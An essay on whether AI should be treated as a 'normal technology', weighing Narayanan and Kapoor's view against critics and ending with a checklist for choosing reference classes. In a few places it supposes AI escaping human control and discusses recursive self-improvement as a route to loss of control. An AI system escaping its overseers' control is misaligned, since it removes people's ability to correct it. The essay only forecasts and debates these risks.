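In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls whether AI is a normal technology the "fundamental question" in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is, and compare it to electricity and the internet. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect slow adoption and argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly starts advancing much faster.

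"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should try to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. It doesn't try to describe what comes after the world it predicts, and compares doing so to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

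Narayanan and Kapoor present all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities, which is a serious gap when the subject is catastrophe. If AI had a 90% chance of behaving like electricity and a 10% chance of escaping human control, their median forecast would be correct, and people would still be right to warn about disaster.

The word "normal" has also caused confusion. A legal scholar's review on Jotwell, a site that recommends scholarship, predicted that people would misinterpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan has since compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution, the biggest break in the history of economic growth. By that standard, their forecast is not mundane. Anyone who wants to draw a normalcy prior from their essay has to lower its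 estimate of how much change AI will bring.

Critics have objected to the choice of reference class on several grounds. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects wouldn't be enough to place AI with past technologies. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but they may not stay that way. The megafauna extinctions support this objection. Humans had existed for a very long time before most of them, and an observer who judged humans by their first hundred thousand years would have seen nothing unusual.

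The same history suggests that pace matters, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on another point. According to Freitas-Groff, humans wiped out 62–80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. If AI spreads slowly, people should have a better chance of adapting to it, although the animals of Africa had far longer than a few decades to adapt to humans.

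In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) claims that the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. The pseudonymous blogger sees no reason why it won't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train AI on the recordings. After the progress of the past two years, it is reasonable to ask anyone who thinks some ability is permanently out of AI's reach to explain why. But two people could agree that AI will surpass humans at everything and still disagree about whether humans could keep it under control.

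The political scientist Henry Farrell prefers a different class. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, which turn a complicated society into simplified information that people can act on. This is close to Freitas-Groff's class of governments and corporations, which control a large share of the world's resources. Markets and bureaucracies haven't wiped out humanity, but individuals often find them hard to resist or change. Someone who uses this class will worry less about extinction and more about who runs the systems and whether anyone can refuse to deal with them.

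### What the two sides say after the progress of 2026

Narayanan (2026) now attaches a condition to his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told a machine learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems that speed up the next round of improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He thinks no milestone that a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

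Later that year AI solved two Millennium problems. Those results count against predictions of slow progress in AI capabilities, but they only weakly test Narayanan's main claim. A mathematical proof needs no new factories, customers or laws, so it can arrive long before AI changes the rest of the economy. In October, after the first proof, he still defended the comparison with past revolutionary technologies on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

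The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its own question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Some people who aren't worried about superintelligence object too. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk to educators, Watters (2026) treated calling AI normal as a rhetorical choice.

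The best evidence so far on Narayanan's condition comes from METR, which examined AI research at Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in earlier years. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On those figures, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in earlier years.

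Salvaggio is sceptical. He says that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact figure. But even a smaller acceleration would matter, because AI would be speeding up its own development, which electricity and telephones did much more weakly.

One doubling of speed isn't runaway improvement, because research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI would have to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. In the growth model, this means *b* must be greater than zero. Several years of measurements could show whether it is, but a single year of data can't.

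That would be some progress in an often unproductive argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. A measurable condition is much better because Narayanan and his critics can look at the same research speeds and agree in advance on what would count as a break.

### A checklist for choosing a reference class

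1. **Write down the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out.** Reject a class such as "technologies that spread slowly" if the question is whether AI will spread slowly.
2. **Match the outcome.** A class of extinctions leaves out a permanent loss of control, and a class of inventions that arrived late is evidence about dates, not about whether they were dangerous.
3. **Match the cause.** Name what would do the damage, and check that the past cases had it too.
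4. **Ask who would have recorded a disaster.** If the answer is nobody, use smaller disasters or other species.
5. **Separate false alarms from prevented disasters.** Count a disaster as prevented only if people removed its cause and there is evidence that the danger was real.
6. **Look for a change in whatever produced the trend.** A long record is a poor guide once its cause has changed.
7. **Count the independent cases.** Even if each case carried a one-in-three risk of catastrophe, ten in a row would turn out harmless about 2% of the time.
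8. **Try the class that an opponent would choose.** If the two answers differ by a factor of ten or more, give the range and explain which comparison accounts for the difference.
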